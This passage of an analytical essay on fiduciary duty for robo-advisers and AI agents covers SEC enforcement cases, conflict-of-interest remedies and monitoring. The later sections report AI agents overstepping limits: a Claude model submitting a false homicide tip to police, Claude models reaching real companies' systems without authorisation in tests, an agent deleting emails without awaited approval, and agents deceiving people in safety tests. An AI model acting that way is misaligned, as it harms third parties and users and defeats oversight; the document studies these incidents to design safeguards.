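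The concern about misleading clients applies well beyond investment advice. Most people who use an AI agent will accept its terms without reading them. If the agent later costs them money, they may then read the terms and assume a disclaimer is binding, even if a court would not enforce it.

### Certified computer models in pension law

American pension law is stricter. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) generally prohibits an adviser to a workplace pension plan from giving advice that affects the adviser's own pay. In 2006 Congress added an exemption, section 408(g), with two ways to qualify.

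The first is fee leveling, which means that the adviser's pay doesn't depend on which investments the worker chooses. The second lets the adviser's pay vary, provided the advice comes from a certified computer model. The process works as follows:

1. The model asks the worker for the relevant facts. The Legal Information Institute's *29 CFR § 2550.408g-1*, a copy of the regulation, lists her age, time horizon, risk tolerance, current investments, other assets or income, and preferences.
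2. The model considers all the investment options in the plan, with some exceptions, and doesn't give inappropriate weight to any of them. It can leave out options that the worker asks it to exclude.
3. Before the adviser uses the model, an independent investment expert certifies in writing that it meets the requirements. The text published by J. J. Keller, which produces compliance guides, puts the duty to obtain this certificate on the adviser.
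4. If the adviser makes material changes to the model, it needs a new certificate, as J. J. Keller also sets out.
5. An independent auditor checks the whole arrangement at least once a year.

The worker also has to approve the trades, so the exemption doesn't cover a program that invests at its own discretion.

Certification addresses a weakness of disclosure by having an expert examine the model on the worker's behalf. The expert could take two nearly identical funds and switch which one pays the adviser. If the recommendation followed the payment, the model would fail. This test wouldn't catch a fixed cash allocation like Schwab's, which would stay the same whatever the bank earned. To catch that, the expert would have to compare the portfolio with one built only for the client's benefit.

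The approach relies on an expert's judgment of what counts as "inappropriate" weight, and the adviser selects the expert and normally pays for the work. It also depends on a model that stays unchanged long enough to test and a short menu of investments. A plan might offer 20 funds, while a shopping agent chooses among millions of products and may run on a new model every few months. If each update needed a certificate, the maker would have a strong incentive to call most updates immaterial.

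### The conflict rule the SEC withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a different remedy for brokers and advisers that use predictive technology. A firm would have had to examine whether any such technology it used with investors took the firm's own interests into account. If the technology put those interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, and could not have relied on disclosure alone.

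Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, worried about systems that optimize for the firm's revenue as well as the customer's interest. Supporters had good reason to doubt that disclosure could solve this problem. A brochure can disclose that a fund pays a commission, but it can't usefully describe thousands of personalized prompts that change daily. A system that learns how each client responds could also work out when she is most likely to trade, without anyone at the firm knowing it had.

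Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the proposal. Critics objected that it covered almost any method for predicting or guiding investors' behavior, which could include an ordinary spreadsheet. They expected firms to drop useful tools rather than test and document all of them. They also argued that existing duties covered the problem, and they saw no reason to abandon disclosure, which had been the basis of the law since *Capital Gains*.

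The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. The critics were right that the definition was too broad, since a rule that covered spreadsheets would have created paperwork that obscured the real problem. They were only partly right that existing duties were enough. An adviser must already eliminate or reduce a conflict that it can't explain to clients, but the proposal would have explicitly required the firm to look for one. Without that requirement, a firm that never tests its model may truthfully report that it knows of no conflict. Since the 1963 decision treats unconscious bias as part of the problem, a narrower rule on testing would have been a natural extension of it.

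### An AI agent that earns from what it buys

Suppose Ruth asks an AI agent to buy a particular washing machine. One shop sells it for $600 and pays the agent's maker nothing. Another sells it for $640 and pays a commission of $50. Imagine that the agent gives each offer a score and picks the highest:

score = −price + *k* × commission

The number *k* is the weight on the maker's income. A loyal agent has a *k* of zero and picks the $600 offer. An agent picks the $640 offer only if *k* is above 0.8, because *k* × 50 must be more than the $40 difference in price. If the prices differed by $2, any *k* above 0.04 would be enough.

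A small *k* therefore affects what Ruth buys only when the difference in price is small, not when it is large enough that she might notice. If she loses $2 on each of 300 purchases a year, she loses $600 a year, or $24,000 over 40 years, without any single receipt looking wrong.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) uses Amazon as its main example. In April 2025 Amazon introduced Buy for Me, an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 it combined Buy for Me with other features in Alexa for Shopping, which uses a customer's shopping history and preferences to recommend products. Amazon has reasons to favor its own products and its advertisers, and it doesn't tell users how the agent weighs them against alternatives.

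This is evidence of an incentive to steer users, but Genasci Smith and colleagues don't measure whether Amazon's agent does so. Steering could plausibly work and go unnoticed, since participants in Takayanagi and colleagues' study couldn't tell good advice from bad, and the openly persuasive chatbot in Velez and colleagues' trial changed people's minds. But neither experiment involved an agent with something to sell, so they don't show how often such steering happens.

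Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works especially badly for agents, because the user doesn't see the options the agent rejected. If Ruth has let her agent accept routine terms and conditions, it could also accept, on her behalf, the notice that describes its own maker's conflict of interest. Genasci Smith and colleagues would make the companies behind such agents fiduciaries, at least in areas such as finance and health care.

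Each remedy from investment and pension law would require something different from the washing-machine agent's maker.

| Remedy | What the maker would have to do | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Show Ruth the commission and the $600 offer before she buys | She stops reading after the first few purchases |
| Fee leveling | Earn the same amount whichever shop the agent picks | The maker may still favor its own products |
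| Certification | Have an independent expert test the agent before release and after material changes | The agent may change too often, and buys too many kinds of goods |
| Neutralization | Find and remove the influence of commissions, so that *k* is zero | The influence may come from training, with no visible *k* to change |

The maker could also pass the commission on to Ruth. The $640 machine would then cost her $590, making it the cheaper of the two, and the agent would have a good reason to choose it. This would remove the conflict over commissions, but the maker would have to charge her openly for the service.

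Neutralization is the hardest to verify. Nobody writes a *k* into a language model, and its maker may not know whether training has produced something similar. To check, the maker could give the agent the same request many times and change only which shop pays a commission, much as Bakshi and colleagues changed a single answer in a client's profile. If the agent's choices followed the commission, the maker would have found a conflict to remove. This test wouldn't detect a constant preference for the maker's own store, so the maker would also need to compare the agent's choices with those of a buyer who had no stake in which shop got the sale.

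For everyday shopping, fee leveling looks like the best starting point, because a payment contract is easier for an outsider to check than a model is. Disclosure can then cover the remaining conflicts, which should be few enough for Ruth to read about. An agent that manages her savings can do more damage with one decision, so the cost of independent certification is easier to justify.

### Ruth's interest-free account

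A conflict can also arise without the firm doing anything new. Suppose Ruth decides at 52 to stop earning interest, and her robo-adviser moves the $48,000 in her bond funds to an interest-free account at its affiliated bank. If the bank can lend the money at 4 percent, it earns the $1,920 a year that she has given up.

Ruth chose to forgo the interest, so she might not mind losing it. But she may well mind that the bank lends her money at interest, and she can't object if she doesn't know about it. Her agreement at 30 couldn't have prepared her for this, because neither she nor the firm expected her values to change.

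The firm should therefore tell her what the bank does with the money and how much it expects to earn from it. It should also look outside its own group for an account or investment that fits her rule, even though this could cost its bank $1,920 a year.

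## Testing, monitoring and enforcement

Ruth can't easily check what her firm does with her interest-free account. She sees a balance, a list of holdings and some trades. She relies on the firm to check that its software does what the firm promised, and on regulators to check the firm.

### Watching the software as well as the client

An adviser's duty of care includes a duty to monitor any account it manages continuously. The firm monitors the account to check that its software still handles it as it should. This is separate from updating the client's profile, which the firm does to check that its information about the client is still true.

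A robo-adviser's software and its client profiles can fail independently. After Ruth's divorce, the software worked as designed, but her profile was out of date. If a coding error had stopped the rebalancing, her portfolio would have drifted even with an accurate profile. The firm also has to monitor the investments, since a fund that suited her at 30 may later raise its fees or change what it holds.

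Software can fail without clients noticing. Clients complain within the hour if a firm's website crashes, but if the software fails to make a sale that would have cut a client's tax bill, nothing appears on her screen. To notice, she would need to know both tax law and the price history of her funds.

### What examiners found in 2021

The SEC's *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) reported on firms that provided robo-advice or claimed to. Dechert, a law firm, summarized the main findings in *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021).

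| Finding | Share of the firms |
|---|---|
| Received a deficiency letter | Nearly all |
| Had inadequate compliance programs | Most |
| Did not test whether the software's advice fitted clients' objectives | Many |
| Made inaccurate or incomplete disclosures, or left them out | Many |
| Used liability waivers that could conflict with their fiduciary duty | More than half |
| Had faults in their advertising | More than half |
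| Did not qualify for the internet-adviser exemption | Nearly half of those relying on it |

A deficiency letter tells a firm what examiners want it to fix. It isn't a penalty, and it can cover a paperwork lapse as well as a harmful error, so the fact that nearly all the firms received one doesn't mean that nearly all of them harmed their clients. The third row is more worrying, because a firm that has never tested its advice against its clients' objectives can't know whether its software serves them well.

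Some firms had no procedures for checking that their algorithms worked as intended or that rebalancing happened as promised. Stradley's *SEC Spotlight on Robo-Advisers* (2021) quotes the examiners' concern that poor supervision could let through "coding errors or coding insufficient to address unforeseen or unusual market conditions".

The examiners also found that many firms neglected the duty to update client profiles. Some had no adequate procedure for asking whether a client's circumstances had changed. Firms that relied on Rule 3a-4 often failed to make the yearly contact or send the quarterly notices, according to Stradley. Some offered clients technical support but nobody who knew their accounts. Others did not let clients restrict their investments, or discouraged them from doing so by warning of "negative consequences" without explaining what these were. Ruth could have faced any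 of these obstacles when she tried to give up interest at 52.

Many companies rent their robo-advice software from another firm, put their own brand on it, and generally can't change the code. Many told examiners that the supplier notified them of changes, but some had no procedures for assessing how the supplier tested its software. A company that builds an AI agent on another company's model is in much the same position, because it is responsible to the user for software it can't inspect or keep from changing.

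### What the better firms did

Examiners saw some firms test their algorithms at least quarterly. The developers often ran these tests with portfolio managers, compliance staff, internal auditors or IT staff. Some firms also used exception reports, which list accounts where something looks wrong. Most firms limited who could change the code and told compliance staff in advance about substantive changes or overrides. Sidley's *SEC Identifies Deficiencies From Its Electronic Investment Advice Initiative* (2021) adds that firms should document their test results.

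Firms with effective compliance programs had no deficiencies in portfolio management, custody or record-keeping. This is weak evidence that the programs caused the good results, because firms that are careful about compliance are probably careful about most other things too.

How much quarterly testing helps depends on what the tests cover. If faults start at random times and every test catches them, they go undetected for a month and a half on average. If each test independently has an even chance of catching a fault, the average rises to four and a half months. But tests of ordinary software aren't independent. The same test on the same code gives the same result, so a test that misses a fault in January will miss it again in April. The firm therefore has to keep adding new test cases, especially from clients' complaints.

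A useful test case could be as simple as the 35-year-old man who needs $50,000 of his $60,000 for a house in two years. Under the earlier assumptions, any portfolio with more than 33 percent in stocks is wrong for him. Before releasing a new version of its software, the firm can run it on his case and those of a few hundred other invented clients.

Dechert argues that the SEC asks too much because, under rules written for human advisers, the consistency of software counts as a failure to give individual advice, when it is one of software's main strengths. Dechert also says that some of the SEC's expectations assume coordination between compliance staff, investment managers and programmers that "is not yet practicable". The first complaint has some merit. The Betterment case is a good answer to the second, because thousands of clients lost money when that coordination was missing.

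### Wealthfront and the missing check

The SEC brought its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers in December 2018. One was against Wealthfront, over its tax-loss harvesting.

A wash sale is a sale at a loss that the investor can't deduct that year because she buys the same fund, or a substantially identical one, within 30 days. Suppose the software sells a client's fund at a $2,000 loss on March 3, then buys the same fund back on March 20 when it rebalances her account. At a 25 percent tax rate, she misses a $500 tax saving that year, though she may be able to use the loss in a later one.

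From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid any trade that might trigger a wash sale. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), Wealthfront had not programmed its software to do this. Both rebalancing and trades that clients ordered themselves could cause wash sales, which occurred in at least 31 percent of the accounts enrolled in the service.

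Wash sales made up only about 2.3 percent of the losses Wealthfront harvested between 2014 and 2016. The order gives no dollar total and doesn't require the firm to compensate clients. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered unrelated advertising violations, and had to send every client a copy of the order. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, as is usual in these settlements.

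Wealthfront could have left its software unchanged and told clients that wash sales might occur. Its violation was making the false statement and having no procedure for checking what it wrote against what its software did.

### Betterment's slower scans and coding errors

Betterment's software originally scanned each account for tax losses every trading day. In January 2016 the firm's trading volume had grown too large for this, so it split clients into two groups and scanned them on alternate days. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) found that the firm did not analyze what the change would cost clients or tell them about it. Betterment's website still described daily scans, and whenever the service made a trade, clients got an email that described it as working for them "every day".

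The change mattered most for brief falls in price. If a fund drops below its purchase price for a single day, scans on alternate days will miss the drop half the time. They will always catch a drop that lasts two trading days, though perhaps not at the lowest price. Betterment went back to daily scans on April 24, 2019. By then, about 25,000 clients had lost roughly $1.9 million in potential tax benefits, an average of about $76 each.

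A second problem began in September 2017, when Betterment started letting clients combine its portfolios with those of outside managers. The two sometimes held the same funds, so selling a fund in one and buying it in the other could cause a wash sale. Betterment sensibly programmed the software not to harvest losses where that could happen. But it didn't tell clients that combining portfolios could reduce their tax savings, and at least 3,200 accounts lost about $1 million in total.

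Two coding errors caused the largest losses per account. One began in November 2015 and switched off harvesting for more than 600 joint trust accounts whose owners had switched it on. The other began in April 2016, when two client databases failed to connect properly, and did the same to at least 150 accounts. Together the errors cost at least 700 accounts about $1.1 million, an average of nearly $1,600 each.

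Betterment found neither error itself. A client asked about the first in June 2018, and an outside adviser's inquiry led to the discovery of the second in January 2019. An adviser with several clients on the platform can compare their accounts, which a single client can't do.

An exception report could have found both errors much sooner. If nine in ten similar accounts harvest at least one loss a year, and the years are independent, a working account has about a 1 percent chance of harvesting none for two years running. Bad luck could explain one such account, but it could not explain hundreds of joint trust accounts with no harvested losses.

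Betterment also handled the repairs badly. It fixed the joint trust error but told no other affected clients, because it wrongly concluded that they had lost nothing. After the database error, which had lasted nearly three years, it told clients that they might have missed opportunities "in 2018" and paid some of them partial credits for that year. It also credited about $9,000 to the clients of the adviser who had asked about overlapping portfolios, while other affected clients got nothing.

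In July 2018, a few weeks after it learned of the joint trust error, Betterment added a sentence to its contract disclaiming liability for failing to harvest losses. The SEC didn't link the two events, but it found that the firm hadn't notified existing clients of the change. Under the contract, clients had to check the website periodically for changes.

In July 2017, Betterment adopted a policy that required compliance staff to consider whether a change to its algorithms made a disclosure out of date. The statements about daily scanning still stayed in its disclosures for another 21 months. The SEC found that the firm lacked adequate procedures for communication between engineers and compliance staff until April 2021. The engineers knew about the slower scans from the first day, so this failure had little to do with detecting the change.

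Betterment paid $9 million into a fund for affected clients. Betterment (2023) said the problems involved less than 1 percent of all the losses it had harvested, and it expected the median payment to be under $100. Some clients could still have lost far more, since most of those affected had only the slower scans.

### Wahed's promise of continuing religious compliance

Wahed Invest runs a robo-adviser for people who want to invest according to Islamic law, or Shari'ah. It said in its marketing that it excluded companies that earn money from interest, alcohol, gambling and several other activities, or that exceed certain debt limits. It also promised each client a yearly report on "purification", which means giving any income from forbidden activities to charity.

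A promise to keep a portfolio compliant with Islamic law needs continual checking, because a company that was acceptable at first can later take on debt or buy a casino. Wahed paid an outside firm to assess its investments periodically, but the SEC's *In the Matter of Wahed Invest LLC* (2022) found that Wahed had no written procedures for keeping portfolios compliant over time or for calculating purification amounts. The SEC did not find that any particular holding broke Islamic law.

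Wahed also told clients that it rebalanced their portfolios periodically, but from at least September 2018 to July 2019 it had no rebalancing policy and did no rebalancing. This period ended when the firm moved more than $13 million of clients' money into its own new fund without first disclosing its conflict of interest, much as SoFi had done three months earlier.

The SEC fined Wahed $300,000 and required it to hire an independent consultant, whose review had to cover the firm's procedures for religious compliance. The SEC didn't need to decide what Islamic law requires in order to hold Wahed to a reasonable process for keeping its promise. The same approach would work for a client who wants to avoid weapons makers or fossil fuels.

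### How long the faults lasted

| Fault | How long it ran | Accounts known to have been affected | Estimated loss | From its start to the SEC's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront did not check for wash sales | 3 years 7 months | At least 31% of those enrolled | Not given | 6 years 2 months |
| Betterment scanned on alternate days but promised daily scans | 3 years 3 months | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | 7 years 3 months |
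| Betterment did not disclose limits on harvesting for mixed portfolios | 1 year 4 months | At least 3,200 | $1 million | 5 years 7 months |
| Betterment's coding errors switched off harvesting | About 2 years 8 months each | At least 700 | $1.1 million | 7 years or more |
| Wahed did not rebalance | At least 10 months | Not given | Not given | 3 years 5 months |

Every fault ended years before the SEC's order, so enforcement did little to shorten them. It mainly compensated some of the clients and gave other firms a reason to look for similar faults. These cases can't show how long a typical fault lasts, because firms may find and fix many small ones before a regulator hears of them.

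The penalties varied widely relative to the firms' size. Wealthfront managed about $11 billion in 2018. At a fee of 0.25 percent, its $250,000 penalty was a little over three days' revenue. The same calculation gives about 39 days for Betterment. Wahed managed $147 million in March 2021 and charged at most 0.79 percent, so its penalty was at least three months' revenue. A large firm might reasonably regard a penalty like Wealthfront's as cheaper than a proper testing program, although it would also have to consider the publicity.

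### What enforcement catches and what it misses

All three orders compare what a firm wrote with what its software did. A regulator can show the mismatch from the written promise, the code and the trading records, and doesn't have to prove intent. Uniform errors also help investigators, because one fault in the code explains errors in thousands of accounts, and losses of $76 add up to a case worth bringing.

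Later cases mostly follow the same pattern. In March 2024 the SEC penalized two small advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 it imposed $90 million in penalties on Two Sigma, a fund manager that invests by algorithm. Employees had recognized weaknesses in the firm's models by March 2019, but the firm didn't address them until August 2023. Meanwhile, an employee made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma isn't a robo-adviser, but its case shows why examiners care about who can change the code.

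A poor fit between one client and her portfolio is much harder to detect. When Ruth is 45 and divorced, her account passes every technical test. The software holds the portfolio it promised, rebalances on time and charges the right fee. In a good year she earns more than she would have in a suitable portfolio, so her returns don't reveal the problem either. If stocks crash and she loses her job, her investment loss will look the same as other clients' losses.

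None of the three orders is about a client whose portfolio was unsuitable. The 2021 examinations came closer, because examiners criticized firms for asking clients too few questions. The examiners could establish that a firm's process was inadequate without identifying any client in an unsuitable portfolio.

Regulators can also sample individual pieces of advice. In Regulatory Guide 255, its 2016 guidance on digital advice, Australia's regulator, ASIC, expects a qualified person to review a sample of the advice that a firm's software produces, and expects the firm to be able to suspend the service when it finds an error. ASIC later took action over digital advice from the firm Lime FS. A reviewer who reads Ruth's whole file might well ask about her withdrawal at 45. Such reviews cost much more per client than automated tests, so a firm can only do a few and should start with files that have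 large withdrawals or old profiles.

### A false tip to the police

AI agents can do things that no robo-adviser can, and their developers have had trouble noticing some of them. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test. The model had to make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

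It therefore took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, so the practical harm seems to have been slight. That was luck, because Anthropic did nothing to cause the tip to be marked as spam.

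A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, although Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A program can easily check whether an agent has submitted a form, but deciding whether a submission is destructive takes judgment, and the model's judgment was poor in this case.

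Anthropic found the problem itself, and 72 days is quick compared with Betterment's coding errors, but the problem was also easier to detect. Betterment's errors left clients' accounts looking normal. The police tip was recorded in full, and anyone reading the log would have recognized it as wrong, so the delay came from nobody reading it.

The delay was longer in an earlier case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems because of a faulty setup. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and had Claude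 review those. It found no other incident as severe.

Searching on this scale is possible only because the company kept the transcripts. Betterment, by contrast, had no accurate record of which clients had switched on harvesting between March 2016 and October 2017, so it couldn't tell the SEC when asked. Searching old logs can't undo an agent's actions, though. A firm can repay a missed tax saving with interest three years later, but if detectives had acted on the false tip, no payment would have given them back their time or spared the victim's family.

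After the incident, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases found as having minimal real-world impact. Cutting off access is a sound response in a test, but a company whose customers rely on an agent to pay their bills can't switch it off so easily. The company would need a way to stop one kind of action without stopping the rest.

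### What the provider of an agent would need

The first requirement is a log of what the agent did, what information it had at the time, which version of the model it was using, and what the user had authorized. ASIC expects firms to be able to reconstruct changes to their algorithms over seven years, which is generous for most purposes. But an instruction Ruth gives at 52 still matters at 79, so the provider should keep the record of her instructions for as long as the agent acts for her. It can delete the rest of the log much sooner, because a complete record of her life over five decades would itself be a danger to her.

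With good logs, the provider can replay old decisions by giving a new version of the agent the same facts and checking whether it would act differently. Unlike ordinary software, a language model may give different answers to the same input, so the provider has to run each case many times. Even then, rare failures can go undetected. If an agent completes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure, the provider can be about 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. If customers give the agent a million similar tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 3,000 failures a day.

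Tests before release therefore can't replace monitoring afterwards. The provider should also add a check before the agent does anything that is hard to reverse, such as making a large payment or sending a report to the authorities. A simple rule that the agent may not submit forms without approval would have stopped the Philadelphia tip.

The provider's promises should also be specific enough for somebody else to test. A regulator can check "We scan your account every trading day" against the records, but "We always act in line with your values" would be nearly impossible to enforce. However, a firm that gets into trouble for precise promises may start making vaguer ones. The SEC's cases could have encouraged this, and Betterment's new disclaimer about the timing of harvests was a step in that direction. Regulators would therefore have to require some specific promises, for instance about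 how often the provider tests the agent and how soon it reports a failure.

When the provider finds a fault, it should look for everyone affected and compensate them without waiting for complaints. Betterment instead paid only the clients of the one adviser who had asked. For many faults, the provider can work out the amount by replaying the decisions with the fault corrected. If a shopping agent favored sellers that paid commission, the provider could rerun each purchase without the commission and refund the difference in price.

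### Ruth's bonds at 60

Suppose Ruth is 60 and has kept $48,000 in her interest-free account for eight years. An engineer changes the rebalancing code to invest large cash balances. The new code treats her account as spare cash and moves the money into bond funds that yield 4 percent.

If the fault lasts three years, about as long as Betterment's, the firm will have spent that time doing the one thing Ruth told it not to do, but she will have nearly $6,000 more than she should. A test that looks for clients who have lost money would not flag her account, and a compensation fund like Betterment's, which covers financial harm, would pay her nothing.

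A nightly comparison of each client's holdings with that client's restrictions would catch this on the first night, if the firm had recorded her rule in a form that software can check and not just as a note in an old chat log.

If the firm finds the fault only after three years, it should sell the bond funds, pay any tax the mistake caused, and tell Ruth what happened. She may want to give the $6,000 to charity, as Wahed's clients do with forbidden income, but the firm should leave that decision to her.

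## Whether these duties should extend to general AI agents

A robo-adviser that put Ruth's money back into bonds would have broken a legal duty, because the firm behind it is a registered investment adviser. If a general AI agent did the same thing, it is unclear whether anyone would have. Some legal scholars and policy researchers would close this gap by making the companies behind AI agents fiduciaries. The argument for doing so has four premises:

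1. An AI agent gives a company power over a person's affairs, and the person's instructions can't cover every decision the agent will make.
2. Fiduciary duty is the law's established way of governing that kind of power.
3. Fiduciary duty leads to better results for the people it protects.
4. The conditions that make it work for investment advice also hold for AI agents.

The first premise is easy to accept, and the last is the hardest.

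### Power under incomplete instructions

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes two justifications for fiduciary duty. One is that the client is vulnerable because she entrusts her money or her body to an expert whose work she can't check. The other is the economic view, which Laby argued against, that the duty fills the gaps in a contract that would cost too much to write in full.

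AI agents fit both accounts. A Cato Institute essay by Jack Solowey gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "help me get my house in order". The user has specified almost nothing, so the agent might reasonably cancel subscriptions, refinance a loan or sell shares. How much power this gives the agent depends on its design. The user keeps most of the control if the agent has to wait for approval before each step, but very little if it acts alone for years.

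But an incomplete contract is not enough to create a fiduciary duty. A plumber's contract is incomplete too, and the law deals with bad plumbing through negligence and consumer protection. Fiduciaries usually have discretion over another person's affairs. Courts sometimes recognize new kinds of fiduciary, and Benthall and Shekman list signs that can persuade them to do so, which are that the agent cultivates trust, presents itself as an expert, and advises someone who relies on it completely. A company that advertises a personal agent as a trusted expert on the user's life could meet that description, though one that sells programmers access to a model probably wouldn't.

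The justification for the duty affects whether users can waive it. They can under the economic view, so basing the duty on users' vulnerability better protects those who accept terms without reading them.

The economic view is still useful on cost because it predicts that a fiduciary will charge more to replace the income it gives up. Suppose an agent's maker earns $60 a year per user in commissions. If loyalty means giving that up, the maker has to charge each user $5 more a month, and some people will go without the agent.

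### What fiduciary duty does to advice

Brokers similarly warned that advice would become too expensive for small savers when American regulators proposed to hold them to a fiduciary standard. Economists have tested the effects of such a standard on annuities, insurance products that people buy to save for retirement or to provide an income during it.

In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, a 2019 working paper, Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared individual annuity sales near the borders between states that impose a fiduciary duty on brokers under common law and states that don't. Customers on the two sides should be similar. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year, or about $12,900 over 20 years on $100,000 that would otherwise earn 5 percent a year. The researchers found that the improvement came mainly from better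 advice rather than from weak firms leaving the market.

Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied a federal rule for brokers in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2022). Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling expensive variable annuities, and sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to customers'. In 2016 the Department of Labor moved to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52 percent, and insurers offered relatively more low-expense ones. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018.

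The border comparison is the stronger design, because other things also changed in the annuity market after 2016. Together, the studies are good evidence that fiduciary duty improves advice when the adviser's pay depends on what the client buys. This evidence is mostly about the duty of loyalty. Neither study tested whether clients are better off when advisers have a duty to update their profiles, which is the duty that matters most over a 50-year delegation.

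Research on robo-advice is also encouraging, but it addresses a different question. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied clients of an Indian brokerage who began using a program that proposed a better mix of shares. Clients who had held only a few shares diversified more, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Clients who were already well diversified traded more and gained little. Both groups became less prone to common mistakes, such as selling winners too early and holding on to losers.

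*The Diversification and Welfare Effects of Robo-Advising* (2024), by Rossi and Stephen Utkus, examined a large American service that combines software with human advisers. Its clients had previously managed their own money. After joining, they held fewer individual shares and actively managed funds, and more low-cost index funds and foreign investments. Their risk-adjusted performance improved.

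In both cases, clients chose to use the service, so some might have improved their portfolios anyway. The results also don't show how much the law contributed. Cheap index funds would have helped the American clients even if the firm had owed them no duty, and all American robo-advisers have a fiduciary duty, so researchers haven't been able to compare them with robo-advisers that lack one. AI agents could soon make that comparison possible, because M1 offers AI advice under a fiduciary duty, while Robinhood hosts trading agents and says it gives no advice. Researchers would have to account for differences between the two firms' customers.

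### How a portfolio differs from an open-ended task

Fiduciary duty works for robo-advisers partly because of conditions that general agents often lack.

| | Robo-adviser | General AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | One registered firm | Perhaps a model developer, an app company and several suppliers of tools |
| What counts as good work | A portfolio that fits the client's profile | Depends on the task |
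| How to measure harm | In dollars, by replaying the trades | Often only partly in dollars |
| Whether a mistake can be undone | Usually, for the price of a trade and some tax | Not once the agent has sent a message or deleted a file |
| Who else it affects | Few people | Anyone the agent contacts |

The lack of an agreed standard mainly affects the duty of care. Benthall and Shekman point out that broad duties become workable when courts and regulators turn them into specific rules for each field. Trustees, for example, must follow the prudent investor rule, which draws on the same portfolio theory that robo-advisers use. No equivalent theory exists for choosing a school or answering a difficult email. One solution is to judge the agent by the standards of the field it is working in. If Solowey's user asks for help getting her house in order, and the agent cancels subscriptions and decides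 to sell her shares, the rules for investment advice would apply only to the sale.

Loyalty is easier to apply across fields, because a court can identify a conflict of interest without knowing what the best decision would have been or how much the user lost. As Genasci Smith and colleagues note, a lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information has breached the duty even if the client loses nothing. If an agent's maker secretly takes a $50 commission on Ruth's washing machine, a court can order the maker to hand over the $50.

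Compensation can't repair some mistakes, so an agent needs reliable checks before it acts. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher at Meta who told her AI agent in February 2026 to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but the agent deleted emails from her inbox anyway.

The largest gap in a fiduciary's duty is that it is owed to the principal and doesn't protect other people. A perfectly loyal agent might reserve tables for Ruth at four restaurants and cancel three of them an hour before dinner, or write false reviews to pressure a shop into giving her a refund. In safety tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, agents took unauthorized actions in 19 of 122 cases, including attempts to deceive real people. More loyalty to the user would not have protected those people. Lawyers have separate duties to the court that limit what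 they may do for a client, and agents would need similar limits.

Agents can also do collective harm while each one serves its own user. Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of Congress, warn that agents trained on similar data could all trade the same way at once and make a crash worse. Ordinary robo-advisers tend to do the opposite, because rebalancing makes them buy stocks after a fall. But if thousands of customers told their agents to sell everything after a 10 percent fall, the agents would all sell together by following their instructions.

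### One agent for two people

A robo-adviser's client is usually easy to identify, but a household agent's may not be. Suppose Ruth and her husband share an agent that pays their bills, reads both their email accounts and manages their savings. When they begin to divorce, each might ask it what the other has been spending.

In Benthall and Shekman's design procedure, a designer first defines the setting the system works in and identifies its principals, and only then assesses what is in their interests. If there are several principals, the designer has to decide how to combine their interests. Loyalty then means aligning the system with the result, and care means following good practice in the field. For conflicts between principals, they borrow a rule from trust law that lets a trustee weight beneficiaries differently, but not out of favoritism or self-interest.

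This works for an ordinary disagreement, such as how much of the couple's savings to hold in stocks. It fails in a contested divorce, where one person's gain is the other's loss. A lawyer generally couldn't represent both sides. The agent should probably keep paying the mortgage, stop telling either person about the other's affairs, and give each a copy of the shared records. The provider should set these rules before either person signs up, since neither will trust a rule it invents during the divorce.

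### Can software meet the standard?

Financial professionals once argued that a program could never exercise enough care to be a fiduciary. In *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* (2017), Ji replied that they were holding robo-advisers to a higher standard than the law sets for human advisers. Ji thought regulators should worry less about the quality of the software's recommendations and more about conflicts of interest, because a firm can program its existing conflicts into an algorithm. To address this, Ji proposed a stricter disclosure rule.

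The Schwab and SoFi cases support Ji's concern about conflicts of interest. The Betterment case suggests that Ji worried too little about the duty of care, because clients lost millions of dollars in tax benefits through slow scans and coding errors that were not designed to favor the firm.

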